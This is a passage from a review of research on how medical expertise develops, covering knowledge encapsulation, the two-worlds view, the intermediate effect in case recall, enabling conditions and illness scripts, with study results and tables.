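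Cutting the reading time from three minutes to 30 seconds shortened explanations to about the same degree at every level of experience. If internists call up a ready-made concept while students build an explanation piece by piece, the cut should have hurt the students much more. Boshuizen and colleagues suggest that the two cases may have been easier for students than the one in their original study.

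In another experiment in the same paper, students, young doctors training in family practice and experienced family doctors described diseases such as shingles. The share of their statements that concerned the fault fell steadily with experience. Fourth-year students explained at length how the virus stays in the nerves, whereas family doctors used brief terms such as "virus" and "weak constitution".

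### The view that science and practice are separate worlds

Vimla Patel's group at McGill University came to a different conclusion from similar observations. In 1987 they wrote that basic science and clinical problem-solving may be areas of knowledge with "very limited overlap", because both students and clinicians had trouble bringing the science into their explanations of a diagnosis. In what became known as the two-worlds view, clinical knowledge sorts a patient's findings into diseases, and biomedical knowledge explains how the body works. Each has its own structure and way of reasoning, and a doctor can make a routine diagnosis without using biomedical knowledge.

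Some of their evidence came from a study of cardiologists. Those who diagnosed a case correctly reasoned step by step from the findings to the disease and hardly mentioned basic science. Those who misdiagnosed it mentioned more basic science, and the extra hypotheses they drew from it left them with more to explain. They may have turned to science because they were already stuck, so the study does not show that the science misled them. Patel's group also compared endocrinologists who did research with endocrinologists who treated patients. The researchers explained a case through detailed mechanisms, and the practitioners mostly through clinical inferences. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to the doctors' daily work, since practitioners see many patients in a short time and have to classify each problem to choose a treatment.

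The 1987 experiment included 24 medical students: six who were just starting, six who had completed the basic sciences but had no clinical training, and 12 who were three months from graduation. They read the case of the man with the infected heart valve, explained it and gave a diagnosis. They then read three texts on the relevant science and explained the case again. Patel and colleagues concluded that biomedical knowledge interferes with diagnosis when students do not yet have a sound classification of diseases, and helps when they do.

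A student who relies on textbook science can end up reasoning in circles. For example, the student reasons that injecting drugs can cause infection and that infection causes fever, then takes the fever and a murmur as signs of an infected heart valve, and finally treats the valve infection as an explanation of the drug use. Mechanisms can plausibly link these findings in any direction, and a student without a firm idea of the disease cannot tell which links count as evidence.

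But if science helps students who can classify diseases, the two worlds must have some connection. Boshuizen and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, made a concession too. In 1988, they found that even second-year students used script-like clinical knowledge before they had learned all the relevant science, and concluded that students first build the two kinds of knowledge separately and gradually integrate them. This fits badly with the idea that clinical knowledge grows out of biomedical knowledge, and it makes the four stages look less like a strict sequence. On this account, the two kinds of knowledge do start out separate in students, and the dispute is about whether they are still separate in experienced doctors.

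### Testing the two views against each other

The encapsulation theory and the two-worlds view agree that experienced doctors rarely mention mechanisms in routine cases and turn to them in difficult ones. They disagree about whether those mechanisms play a part when an internist thinks "sepsis". Under the encapsulation theory, the concept is still linked to knowledge of toxins and arteries, and these links become more active when the internist thinks of it. Under the two-worlds view, "sepsis" is a clinical label that works without those links.

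Evidence from difficult cases therefore cannot decide between the two theories, although both sides have collected it. Schmidt and Boshuizen report that specialists in two fields gave more explanations by mechanism for cases outside their own field than for cases within it. Doctors who saw fewer patients because they did more research also relied more on mechanisms. An encapsulation theorist would say that these doctors were unfolding their concepts or going back to an older layer, while a two-worlds theorist would say that they had left one world for the other.

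Specialists who fall back on mechanisms still have an advantage over students. In *On the constraints of encapsulated knowledge* (2002), Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen expected specialists outside their field to return to detailed biomedical reasoning, and Schmidt and Rikers report that specialists do use more encapsulating concepts when working within their field. But in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect* (2000), neurologists diagnosed heart and lung cases faster and more accurately than sixth-year students. The neurologists had probably kept many of these concepts from their general training.

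Measuring reaction times tests more directly whether mechanisms are active during diagnosis. In *Biomedical knowledge*, Rikers, Schmidt and Moulaert (2005) asked family doctors and advanced students to study a short case and then judge whether a diagnosis or biomedical concept was related to it. The doctors recognised related biomedical items faster than they rejected unrelated ones, and did better than the students on related items of both kinds. Rikers and colleagues took this as support for encapsulation, because in the two-worlds view the case should not have brought the mechanisms to mind. But the question itself could have done so, since a doctor asked whether a toxin is related to a case will think about toxins, whether or not she did so while reading.

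Rikers, Loyens and colleagues (2005), in *The role of biomedical knowledge in clinical reasoning*, avoided this problem with a lexical decision task, in which people only decide whether a string of letters is a real word. If reading a case activates a concept, they should recognise the word for it more quickly. Fifteen family doctors and 20 fourth-year students read 60 short descriptions of signs and symptoms, each followed by a diagnostic term, a biomedical term or a non-word. Both groups were faster with diagnostic terms than with biomedical ones, and the doctors were considerably faster than the students with both. This makes it more likely that doctors' knowledge of mechanisms is active in the background, but they may also recognise medical words quickly because they have read them so often. Ruling that out would require testing medical words unrelated to the case as well.

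An earlier study by Rikers, Loyens and Schmidt (2004) included encapsulating concepts among the items that people judged. Family doctors did better than second- and fourth-year students on every type of item, and did best on the encapsulating concepts. General familiarity with medical language doesn't easily explain the second result, because it should help with all types of item.

Some of the disagreement may be about what "basic science" means. Monajemi (2014), in *The Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, argues that the two-worlds theorists use the term for the body's normal structure and function, whereas the encapsulation theorists use it for what goes wrong in disease. Knowledge of how the arteries regulate blood pressure in a healthy person would then belong to a separate world, and knowledge of how bacterial toxins disturb it would be part of the script for sepsis.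 This cannot be the whole explanation, because Patel and colleagues also asked their participants what had gone wrong in the patient's body.

Both views may be partly right. Van de Wiel, Boshuizen and Schmidt (2000), in *Knowledge restructuring in expertise development*, had students and doctors explain four cases under three time limits. Time pressure made the advanced students' explanations worse. The experts' explanations became less detailed but kept their quality, which suggests that experts leave out mechanisms when they are short of time. Van de Wiel and colleagues explained the results with a network model that combines the two views.

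The answer may also differ between specialties. Klomp et al. (2009), who applied the theory to dentistry, note that other researchers have doubted whether it fits every branch of medicine. In radiology, researchers have found that biomedical knowledge plays a larger part as expertise grows. One reason might be that radiologists look directly at anatomy and have to work out what could have distorted it.

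### Experienced doctors know the mechanisms better than expected

In *The explanation of medical concepts by expert physicians, clerks and advanced students*, Van de Wiel, Boshuizen and Schmidt (1999) asked internists, advanced students and clerks (students working in hospitals) to explain 20 clinical concepts in about two minutes each. More experienced people generally gave fuller, better and more fluent explanations, even though doctors might be expected to become slower and clumsier at explaining mechanisms if they seldom think about them. For some concepts, the students and clerks matched the internists in quality, but their explanations were less fluent and coherent.

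Van de Wiel and colleagues presented this as support for encapsulation, and Rikers and colleagues interpreted their own results likewise. Yet in 2007, Schmidt and Rikers listed van de Wiel's study and two of Rikers's as contrary to the theory's predictions, because experienced doctors were better or faster with biomedical knowledge than advanced students. The findings could count both ways because the theory holds that doctors keep their biomedical knowledge, which these studies confirm, but rarely use it in detail, which the studies make harder to believe. The change of mind in 2007 was a useful correction, because a theory is difficult to refute if slow and fast experts both count as support for it.

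Schmidt and Rikers infer that doctors use biomedical knowledge in their work more often than the theory had assumed. They might use it when choosing a treatment, explaining an illness to a patient or teaching. But most of these studies compare groups who already differ in age, training and much else, and Schmidt and Rikers ask for more experiments.

The theory's founders also disagree about it. Geoffrey Norman was one of the three people who proposed it in 1990, but in 2002 Eva, Norman and colleagues concluded from a study of memory for cases that their data appear to rule out an encapsulated form of expert memory. They thought it more likely that experts read a case as a whole, while students work through its details.

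### Learning the causes of symptoms

Norman also took part in the experiments that come closest to showing that knowing mechanisms helps people diagnose. In studies from 2005 and 2006, which Schmidt and Rikers summarise, Nicole Woods and colleagues taught some students a list of features for each of several diseases and taught others the biomedical causes behind the features. Both groups did about equally well on a diagnostic test immediately afterwards, but a week later the students who had learned the causes did better.

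Schmidt and Rikers think that causes connect a set of symptoms in a way that a list does not. Someone who has memorised that sepsis involves fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure may forget the last item, but can work it out again if they know that the infection widens the arteries. The delay before testing matters, because a test on the day of learning would have suggested that the mechanisms made no difference.

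These experiments meet the standard that Norman set for all theories of expert knowledge, because the researchers decided who learned what and then measured diagnosis. But the participants were students, and a week is short compared with a career. The experiments show that learning disease mechanisms can improve later diagnosis, but not that an internist uses those mechanisms when she recognises her hundredth case of sepsis. A statistical analysis that Schmidt and Rikers cite found that biomedical knowledge is only indirectly related to clinical competence, as one would expect if it contributes mainly through clinical knowledge.

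Woods and colleagues also tested whether students had formed encapsulating concepts by themselves. They showed the students new concepts that summed up the mechanisms, and those who had learned the causes were better at recognising them. Having such concepts also seemed to speed up their work on cases. These results are hard to reconcile with the 1995 conclusion of Boshuizen and colleagues that encapsulation requires using knowledge repeatedly in diagnosis, and that one or a few cases are not enough. In 1993, Schmidt and Boshuizen had left open whether people encapsulate knowledge gradually or in a single step. The students in these experiments seem to have encapsulated knowledge quickly, from instruction and without years of practice on patients.

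## Why do advanced students remember more of a case than specialists do?

Advanced medical students recall more of a written case than either beginners or experienced doctors do. Researchers call this the intermediate effect. It became one of the main pieces of evidence for the theory that doctors condense their knowledge as they gain experience, so the long argument about how reliable the effect is and what causes it also bears on that theory.

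Psychologists had expected specialists to remember more about a patient than students do. Experts remember more than beginners in chess, go, computer programming and mental calculation. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, also cite an experiment in which people who knew a lot about baseball remembered more of a report of a game than people who knew little. The usual explanation is that knowledge gives new information something to attach to.

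Norman thinks recall was a poor test to borrow from chess. A chess player has to keep track of every piece, whereas a doctor gains little from gathering and remembering large amounts of patient data. This could explain why specialists recall no more than other people, but it doesn't explain why advanced students recall more than specialists.

### One patient, three reading times

In a typical experiment, people read half a page about a patient for two or three minutes. The researchers then take the text away and ask them to write down everything they remember, explain what is going wrong in the body, and give a diagnosis. To measure recall, the researchers break the text and the answers into propositions, each joining two ideas. For example, Schmidt and Boshuizen get four propositions from one sentence about a heart: the heartbeat felt on the chest wall is in its normal place, there is a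 murmur over the aortic valve, the murmur is grade 2 out of 6, and it occurs while the heart is relaxing. The recall score is the number of propositions in a person's answer that match the text.

Schmidt, Boshuizen and Hobus (1988), in *Transitory Stages in the Development of Medical Expertise*, used this method with 120 people at the University of Limburg in the Netherlands: 24 internists, 24 medical students from each of the second, fourth and sixth years, and 24 first-year health science students who stood in for laypeople. They all read the case of the young drug user with an infected heart valve (acute bacterial endocarditis), which has 270 words and 71 propositions. Within each group, eight people read it for three and a half minutes, eight for 75 seconds and eight for 30 seconds.

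With three and a half minutes to read the case, the internists recalled less than the health science students and the medical students from all three years, and the fourth-year students recalled the most. With 75 seconds the peak was smaller, and with 30 seconds it disappeared, with the internists and sixth-year students recalling about the same amount and more than the other groups. Students' recall dropped sharply as their reading time shrank, while the internists' recall showed no significant change. But with only eight internists at each reading time, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop.

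The researchers think students use the time to connect each finding to a mechanism, which helps them remember the findings. Internists match the case to a few condensed concepts within seconds, so extra time adds little. The written recall fits this explanation, since internists used five times as many summaries (phrases that combine two or more propositions) as sixth-year students did. One internist, for example, recalled a young man with a high fever and a septic syndrome that suggested drug use, with signs of blood clots from a damaged heart valve.

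The explanations differed in the same way. The patient says a cat bit him, but Schmidt and Boshuizen think this is probably a cover story for the needle marks on his arm. One fourth-year student believed him and included the cat's bacteria in an explanation 42 propositions long. An internist with 11 years of experience explained the case in 10 propositions.

The scoring method probably exaggerates how much of the case the internists had forgotten. Schmidt and Boshuizen calculate that the phrase "septic condition" covers 26 of the 71 propositions in the text. The score counts the propositions a person writes, so an internist who uses this phrase gets credit for about one, though it conveys the gist of more than a third of the case.

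If thinking about mechanisms helps people remember findings, those who explain a case at greater length should also recall more of it. The correlation between length of explanation and amount recalled averaged only 0.34 within the groups, and was about zero in the two least expert groups. Schmidt and Boshuizen's 1993 review reports 0.57 for the same experiment, probably because that figure pools all 120 people and so includes the differences between groups. Neither correlation can show that explaining improves recall, since someone who writes a long answer to one question may well write a long answer to the next.

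### Thinking about the disease before reading

Schmidt and Boshuizen tested whether thinking about mechanisms causes the extra recall by varying how much people thought about them. They recruited 20 people from each of the same five levels. Half of each group had 30 seconds to say everything they knew about endocarditis, and the other half had three and a half minutes. Everyone then read the endocarditis case for 30 seconds and wrote down what they remembered.

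Medical students who had talked about the disease for longer recalled more of the case, and the gain was largest among the more advanced students. The internists recalled the same amount however long they had talked. In the earlier experiment, thirty seconds of reading was too short to produce an intermediate effect, but with this preparation the advanced students again recalled more than both the beginners and the internists.

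This is good evidence about students. The researchers randomly assigned how long each student had to think and gave everyone the same reading time, so what the students had just been thinking about must have caused the difference. The evidence about internists is weaker because it consists of finding no difference among 20 people. Internists may also need only a few seconds to recall what they know about endocarditis, in which case three more minutes of talking would not help, whatever form that knowledge takes.

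### Do specialists remember less, or only write less?

Two findings count against the idea that specialists remember the details but don't bother to write them all down. Schmidt and Boshuizen point out that the internists in the second experiment said more about endocarditis than the students did, so they were willing to take part. Schmidt and Rikers describe a later experiment by De Bruin and colleagues, who led half of their specialists to believe that national experts would judge the quality of their recall. These specialists recalled the same amount and kind of information as the others.

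Memory tests that require little writing can better show whether specialists remember less or merely write less. In *Expert-Novice Differences in Memory*, Eva, Norman and colleagues (2002) asked students, residents and internists to read and diagnose cases, then tested their memory of the cases through free recall, cued recall and recognition. The students consistently did better than the internists, which makes it unlikely that specialists merely write less.

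Schmidt and Rikers cite this recognition result to defend the intermediate effect, whereas Eva and colleagues took it as evidence against encapsulation. But the result seems compatible with encapsulation. A doctor who has stored "sepsis" can work out that the patient had a fever, but not whether it was 40 or 41 degrees, so encapsulation could also make specialists worse at recognising details. Eva and colleagues also think their data rule out the idea that specialists attend mainly to the most informative findings. This counts against the proposal from Patel's group that specialists recall less because they filter out irrelevant information.

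In *The role of encapsulated knowledge in clinical case representations*, Rikers, Loyens and Schmidt (2004) found that family doctors were better than students at judging whether a finding was related to a case, even when the text had stated the finding outright. A doctor who has recognised the disease can make that judgement without remembering the text, so this result does not contradict Eva and colleagues.

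Specialists may also have learned to describe patients in shorthand. Schmidt and Boshuizen take this possibility seriously, because doctors regularly report on their patients and students do so much less. They reply that the effect also appears in tasks without written recall, and that specialists' answers differ in content as well as length. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, since "septic" is both a useful abbreviation and the kind of concept that the encapsulation theory describes.

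Several findings count against the idea that students remember more because they learn the text by heart while specialists try to understand it. In the endocarditis experiment, the researchers presented the case as a diagnostic task, and the participants did not know that a memory test would follow. Learning by heart also would not explain why talking about the disease beforehand improved students' recall. Schmidt and Rikers report that, in a series of experiments, van de Wiel told some people to diagnose a case and others to remember it, and the size of the intermediate effect did not change.

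### Kidney specialists and laboratory results

The best-known exception is *Recall by expert medical practitioners and novices as a record of processing* (Norman, Brooks and Allen, 1989), in which students and nephrologists (kidney specialists) studied cases that consisted only of laboratory results. After diagnosing the cases, the specialists recalled more than twice as much of the data as the students. When the task was to memorise the results, the students did almost as well as the specialists. The specialists even remembered far more of the results irrelevant to the diagnosis than the students did, so they had not filtered those out.

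As Schmidt and Rikers summarise it, the objection from this work is that specialists recall more when their task is to remember rather than to diagnose. The experiment showed nearly the reverse, with the specialists' lead largest after they had made a diagnosis. Norman's explanation is that part of a nephrologist's skill is working out complicated relationships among laboratory values, which requires attending to each value.

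Researchers on the encapsulation side first suspected that the specialists had done better because the cases left out the patient's story. Verkoeijen, Rikers and colleagues (2004), in *Case Representation by Medical Experts, Intermediates and Novices for Laboratory Data*, gave specialists, clerks and fourth-year students six sets of laboratory results, with or without the clinical context. Without the context, specialists recalled more of the results and made worse diagnoses, but much the same was true of the students and clerks, so the missing story could not explain why the specialists had done better. Verkoeijen and colleagues wrote that their findings only partly fitted the theory, and that settling the question would require a method other than free recall.

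Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005), in *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case Recall through the Manipulation of Processing*, found a better explanation for the result of the 1989 experiment, in which participants had to comment on each laboratory result as they read it. They gave nephrologists, advanced students and beginners six cases, with or without an instruction to elaborate on each item. Recall rose with expertise only when participants received this instruction. It improved only the specialists' recall, perhaps because the students had little to add about a result such as a potassium level. The intermediate effect appeared when the same kind of data came with a patient's history and examination.

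Wimmers and colleagues conclude that specialists recall more than students only when something disrupts their normal way of reading a case. Their experiment shows that specialists remember details if they work through them, as students do, but it is less clear that this is an abnormal way for specialists to read. Norman reports that expert nephrologists facing very difficult cases used far more basic science than novices and were much more successful, so specialists may read this way by choice when a case is hard enough.

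### A replication that failed

The result hardest to reconcile with the theory comes from its founders. In *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall*, van de Wiel, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1998) repeated the endocarditis experiment in most respects, but with four internal medicine cases instead of one. Second-, fourth- and sixth-year medical students and internists read each case for three minutes, 75 seconds or 30 seconds. This time recall rose steadily with expertise, and shorter reading times reduced it about equally at every level of expertise.

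The two studies differed because the internists in 1998 recalled more, and van de Wiel and colleagues could not explain why. They concluded that specialists' knowledge is flexible enough for them to represent a case in either condensed or detailed form. This may be true, but a theory that allows both cannot predict how much specialists will recall. The result also undermines the finding that reading time does not affect internists, which was based on one case and eight internists at each reading time.

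Older studies also leave the role of reading time uncertain. Schmidt and Boshuizen argue that two early experiments found no intermediate effect because people had too little time to read. But they describe a 1983 study in which residents and third-year students recalled more than physicians even with 45 seconds for each case. In another study, paediatric cardiologists recalled as much as students and residents immediately after reading, but less a week later.

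Despite one failed replication, many studies have found the effect. Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009), in *The intermediate effect and the diagnostic accuracy in clinical case recall*, tested 61 dental students and 20 specialised dentists on three cases. The fifth-year students recalled more than the dentists and the students in earlier years. In *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, sixth-year students recalled more from heart and lung cases than neurologists did, though the neurologists used a larger proportion of encapsulating concepts. Schmidt and Rikers list further examples involving heart tracings, breast cancer cases and non-medical texts. The effect is common, but researchers cannot fully predict when it will appear.

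### Recall and diagnostic accuracy

Diagnoses improved with experience in nearly all of these studies, whether recall rose or fell. In the endocarditis experiment, the internists recalled less than the medical students but diagnosed better. The same was true of the neurologists and the dentists. In the 1998 study, the internists recalled more and diagnosed better. How much people recall is therefore a poor measure of diagnostic skill.

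The second endocarditis experiment supports this more directly. Talking about the disease for three extra minutes made students remember more of the case but did not make their diagnoses more accurate, even though the researchers had effectively named the right disease beforehand. There is no evidence that forgetting details helps specialists. If specialists remember less because they recognise the disease quickly, teaching students to ignore details would not give them the knowledge they need to do the same.

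The kind of information people remember may matter more than the amount. In *Contextual factors in the activation of first diagnostic hypotheses* (1987), experienced doctors produced almost 50% more correct hypotheses than novices and recalled more contextual information about the patient, especially information directly relevant to the problem. Recall was closely associated with accurate diagnosis only among the experienced doctors.

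## What do doctors learn from patients that books do not teach them?

Experienced doctors may remember a patient's background well because they use it to diagnose. Textbooks also list a disease's enabling conditions, so experienced doctors may not know many more of them than students do, but they may use them better.

Schmidt and Rikers illustrate the effect of such facts with the example of a woman who sees her doctor about a fever during an influenza epidemic. The doctor thinks of influenza. Then the woman says that she has recently been in a region with malaria, which mosquitoes transmit and which can begin much like influenza. Her fever is the same, but because of her trip the doctor now has to consider malaria too.

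Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of malaria against influenza among feverish patients in this town are 1 to 1,000, and that recent travel to such a region is 100 times as common in people with malaria as in people with influenza. After the patient mentions her trip, the odds are 1 to 10. Influenza is still much more likely, but the doctor should order a blood test for malaria because the disease can kill within days. The epidemic is also an enabling condition, since the same fever would be less likely to be influenza in a month without one.

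An enabling condition does not have to cause the disease. Schmidt and Boshuizen give the example of men over 40, who have heart attacks more often than other people, although being a man over 40 doesn't by itself cause one. *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1996) describes the link as a matter of probability in the doctor's mind. A doctor who knows that a patient drinks heavily will think of pancreatitis sooner, even if alcohol turns out not to have caused it.

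Doctors also learn about enabling conditions early. They can see roughly how old a patient is and read the chart before the patient has said much, whereas most signs emerge only after questions and an examination. This early information matters because a doctor who doesn't think of the right disease at the start seldom finds it later. In the McMaster study of randomly selected doctors, cited by Custers and colleagues, doctors almost always settled on the right disease if it was among their first hypotheses, but missed it in about six of seven cases if it was not.

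### A photograph, a chart and one complaint

*Contextual factors in the activation of first diagnostic hypotheses* tested how well doctors use this early information. Hobus, Schmidt, Boshuizen and Patel showed 32 short cases to 18 experienced family doctors and 17 new ones. Each case had three slides, showing a photograph of the patient, the patient's chart, and the complaint the patient came in with. The doctors saw the slides for a limited time, then gave a first hypothesis. Schmidt and Boshuizen report that the experienced doctors were right in almost 40% of the cases (about 13) and the new doctors in 27% (about 9). The scores are low because the doctors could not question or examine the patients.

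This experiment could not show why the experienced doctors did better. They may have learned more from the photograph and the chart, and they may also have known better what a complaint such as stomach pain usually means. In a second experiment, which Hobus and colleagues published in Dutch in 1988, doctors received the complaint either with or without the photograph and the chart.

Schmidt helped run this second experiment and co-wrote three later summaries of it, but the summaries don't agree. In the 1993 review, Schmidt and Boshuizen write that experienced doctors made twice as many correct diagnoses as new doctors when they had all the information. Without the photograph and chart, the experienced doctors' number of correct diagnoses fell to almost half, while the new doctors' barely changed. In 1996, Custers and colleagues wrote that this background information raised accuracy by about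 37% for new doctors and about 75% for experienced ones. In the 2007 review, Schmidt and Rikers describe 16 cases and report that the difference between the groups disappeared without the background information.

The 1993 and 2007 accounts are consistent, because experienced doctors who start out twice as good as new doctors and lose half of their correct diagnoses end up level with them. The 1996 figures, however, imply that the experienced doctors would still have been clearly ahead. Suppose that, with the background information, the new doctors diagnosed 4 of the 16 cases correctly and the experienced doctors 8. Since the information raised their scores by 37% and 75%, the new doctors would have diagnosed about 3 cases correctly from the complaint alone, and the experienced doctors between 4 and 5. The 2007 review cites Hobus's doctoral thesis, so it may describe a different set of cases,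 but the 1993 and 1996 accounts cite the same paper.

In all three accounts, background information helped experienced doctors more than new ones. Schmidt and Rikers also conclude that advanced expertise seems to depend solely on knowledge of enabling conditions, which doctors gain through long practice. The experiment is not enough to support this conclusion, because doctors who have only a complaint to go on cannot show their skill in questioning, examining or interpreting test results, which practice may also improve.

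Schmidt and Rikers also describe a study by Van Schaik and colleagues of how family doctors decide whether to refer patients with stomach and bowel disorders. More experienced doctors used enabling conditions more. Experience also affected how doctors used complaints and signs, an effect that script theory had not predicted.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A 1989 interview study by Hobus, Boshuizen and Schmidt suggests that new doctors do worse mainly for reasons other than not knowing which background goes with which disease. They named a disease and a complaint, such as shingles and a terrible pain in one area of the chest, and asked doctors to describe a typical patient. Custers and colleagues report that new doctors mentioned an average of 2.61 enabling conditions per patient and experienced doctors 3.07, a small gap compared with the difference in diagnosis.

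For their own 1998 study, Custers and colleagues interviewed 90 people in and around Maastricht, including fourth-year students, who had almost no experience with patients, and doctors still training in family practice. Each person described 20 diseases. The researchers analysed 17 of these, leaving out two that were for practice and one that many people misunderstood. Half of the participants described a typical patient with each disease. The other half described its "clinical picture", a request that does not directly invite details such as age or occupation.

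The researchers then sorted every statement into the parts of a script. "An elderly woman", for example, counted as two enabling conditions, one for age and one for sex. The average number of enabling conditions per disease was as follows:

| Group | Number of people | Average clinical experience | Asked for a typical patient | Asked for the clinical picture | Both questions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
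| Fourth-year students | 23 | Almost none | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Sixth-year students | 22 | 2 years | 2.17 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| Doctors training in family practice | 23 | 5.5 years | 2.97 | 1.13 | 2.09 |
| Family doctors | 22 | 13.9 years | 2.47 | 1.57 | 2.06 |

The fourth-year students said little about background factors, or enabling conditions, whether they were asked to describe a patient or the clinical picture. The sixth-year students mentioned more than twice as many when describing a patient as when describing the clinical picture. They knew these facts but did not think of them as part of the disease. Of the three groups, the family doctors mentioned the most when describing the clinical picture, as the researchers had predicted. But they too mentioned more when describing a patient, so the groups differ only in degree.

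Custers and colleagues had not expected the doctors in training to mention more enabling conditions than the family doctors did. They suggest that the doctors in training may have pictured one recent patient in detail, whereas the family doctors described the disease in general and left out what did not matter. The interviews offer little support for this, because age, sex and medical history were by far the most common enabling conditions in every group, and the researchers saw no sign that one group's details were less relevant than another's.

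Their main conclusion is that less experienced doctors often have this knowledge but do not use it when they diagnose. On this view, the new doctors in Hobus's experiments may have known that a disease mostly affects older men, and still failed to think of that disease when they saw an older man's photograph and read the complaint.

One reason may be that people in the interviews started from the name of a disease and described a patient, whereas a doctor making a diagnosis starts from a patient and has to find the disease. INTERNIST-1 had separate ratings for how often patients with a disease have a finding and how strongly the finding suggests the disease. Textbooks usually describe one disease at a time, so a student may have learned from a chapter on pancreatic cancer how common each finding is, but have had little practice in judging how strongly a finding suggests the cancer.

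The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. The participants in the 1998 study made no diagnoses, so Custers and colleagues combined their results with Hobus's results from different participants. They also counted statements without checking their accuracy, so some of the sixth-year students' statements may have been wrong. A stronger test would have the same people describe the diseases and then diagnose patients who have them.

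### Typical and atypical patients

The 1996 experiment by Custers and colleagues used a task closer to diagnosis. Thirty sixth-year students and 30 family doctors read short cases on a computer, one statement at a time. Before each case, the experimenter named a disease. After reading it, the participants decided whether the patient had that disease and estimated the probability as a percentage.

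The researchers wrote four versions of each case for 16 diseases. In the typical version of the kidney stone case, the patient is a 47-year-old storekeeper who took medicine for kidney stones four years ago. He is rolling across the room in pain that comes in sudden attacks and spreads to his groin, and he had blood in his urine earlier that day. In the second version, a 32-year-old office worker with no history of kidney stones has the same symptoms. In the third, the storekeeper has a stabbing pain, a nagging feeling in between, a slight fever and a frequent need to urinate. The fourth combines the office worker's background with these less typical symptoms. Some other cases described a patient who clearly had a different disease from the one the experimenter had named.

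The average probability estimates were as follows:

| Background | Complaints, signs and symptoms | Sixth-year students | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 73% | 80% |
| Atypical | Typical | 62% | 60% |
| Typical | Atypical | 53% | 57% |
| Atypical | Atypical | 41% | 41% |
| Of a different disease | Of a different disease | 12% | 8% |

Atypical symptoms lowered both groups' estimates by about 21 percentage points on average. An atypical background lowered the doctors' estimates by about 18 points and the students' by about 12. The doctors therefore gave more weight to the background, as script theory predicts, but the students also took it into account. Schmidt and Rikers overstate the result when they write in their review that only the symptoms affected the students.

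These students seem to have used patients' backgrounds better than Hobus's new doctors, who had finished medical school, perhaps because the experimenter told Custers's students which disease to consider, whereas Hobus's doctors had to think of it themselves. Once the students had the name, they could check a patient's age and history against what they knew. They seem to have more trouble calling up the right script than comparing a patient with it.

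The family doctors also read the fully typical cases faster, at 190 milliseconds per word, compared with 221 to 232 for all the other versions. The students slowed down more gradually, from 230 milliseconds for the fully typical cases to 268 for the fully atypical ones. A typical background seemed to help the doctors read typical symptoms faster, as expected if the background had already activated the whole script. But this pattern narrowly missed statistical significance, and Custers and colleagues ask for further studies to confirm it.

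The estimates do not show who was right. A 32-year-old woman with blood in her urine and attacks of pain that spread to the groin may well have a kidney stone, and the family doctors' average of 60% for such cases could be too low. A doctor who relies heavily on a typical background will do better with most patients but worse with unusual ones.

### Scripts, prototypes or remembered patients?

Charlin and colleagues describe diagnosis as categorisation, in which the doctor assigns a patient to a disease and can then predict other findings and decide what to do. Psychologists' general theories of categorisation are older than the idea of illness scripts, and two of them offer competing descriptions of what doctors store in memory.

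According to prototype theory, people store a summary of a category's most typical features and compare new things with it. A robin is closer than a penguin to most people's prototype of a bird. Schmidt and Mamede credit Georges Bordage and Zacks with applying this theory to diseases. According to exemplar theory, people also store individual cases and recognise a new one by its resemblance to an earlier one. Geoffrey Norman and Lee Brooks took this view of diagnosis. A doctor might recognise gout in a swollen knee because it looks like one she treated last spring.

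Allen, Norman and Brooks tested the exemplar view in 1988 with first-year medical students, in an experiment that Schmidt and Boshuizen describe. The students learned rules for diagnosing skin diseases, then practised on 24 slides of six diseases, seeing each slide several times and getting feedback on their answers. There were two sets of practice slides, and every student later took the same test, which included ambiguous slides.

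One ambiguous slide might show lichen planus, an itchy inflammatory rash, on a wrist. One practice set would include another case of lichen planus on a wrist, and the other would include a similar-looking wrist with contact dermatitis, a rash caused by something that has touched the skin. The rules did not include where on the body a rash appears, and the students had them in front of them during the test. If the students had simply applied the rules, the practice slides should have made no difference.

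Students who had practised on a similar slide of the right disease diagnosed the test slide correctly 94% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had practised on a similar slide of the wrong disease. The effect was still apparent a week later, after the students had seen more examples. Every ambiguous slide had a look-alike in both practice sets, so the gap combines the help from a good example with the harm from a misleading one, and the two percentages alone don't show how much each contributed.

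Prototypes alone can't easily explain this result. A prototype summarizes many patients, so it should lose details unrelated to the disease, such as the wrist, but those details misled the students. Scripts that contain only general knowledge have the same problem. Schmidt and Boshuizen's theory avoids it by including remembered patients, which it treats as scripts already filled in with one person's facts.

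But they place these memories in the last of their four stages of expertise, and the people in this experiment were in their first year. Schmidt and Boshuizen report similar results with experts, so people seem to use remembered patients at every level. Custers and colleagues suggested in 1998 that the order might be reversed, with doctors in training relying on single patients and experienced doctors on general scripts.

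Evidence that favours scripts over prototypes is weaker. Experienced physicians recall a scrambled case history in the usual order, whereas a prototype is a plain list of typical features with no order. However, doctors also learn to present patients to colleagues in a fixed order, and that habit could produce the same result. The 1996 reading times would also favour scripts if other studies confirmed that a typical background speeds up the reading of typical symptoms. The doctors' probability estimates from the same experiment look more like a simple sum of the effects of background and symptoms. An atypical background lowered the estimates by about 20 points when the symptoms were typical and about 17 when they were not.

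Most of the other findings fit all three theories. Typical patients get higher probability estimates because they match the script's default values, because they are close to the prototype, or because they resemble many patients the doctor remembers. All three also explain how background information can help experienced doctors, since a remembered patient has an age and an occupation too. In the 1998 interviews, half of the participants had to describe a "prototypical patient", and even the fourth-year students did so without trouble, as prototype theory predicts.

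Schmidt and Mamede conclude that several of these theories have some support and that doctors probably store knowledge in more than one form. This is plausible but leaves open when doctors use each form. The materials used in the studies may explain part of the disagreement. The skin experiment used pictures, which contain many details that are hard to put into words, while the studies of scripts mostly used written or spoken descriptions. Doctors may rely more on remembered patients when they look at a rash, and more on scripts when they listen to a patient's history.

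### How many patients, and which ones?

All three theories imply that doctors improve by seeing patients, and the 1998 study gives some idea of how many they need. After the interviews, everyone except the fourth-year students estimated how many patients they had seen with each disease. Across the 17 diseases, the sixth-year students had seen an average of 51 patients, the doctors in training 126 and the family doctors 219. The totals for the more experienced groups are too low, because the scale stopped at "20 or more" patients per disease.

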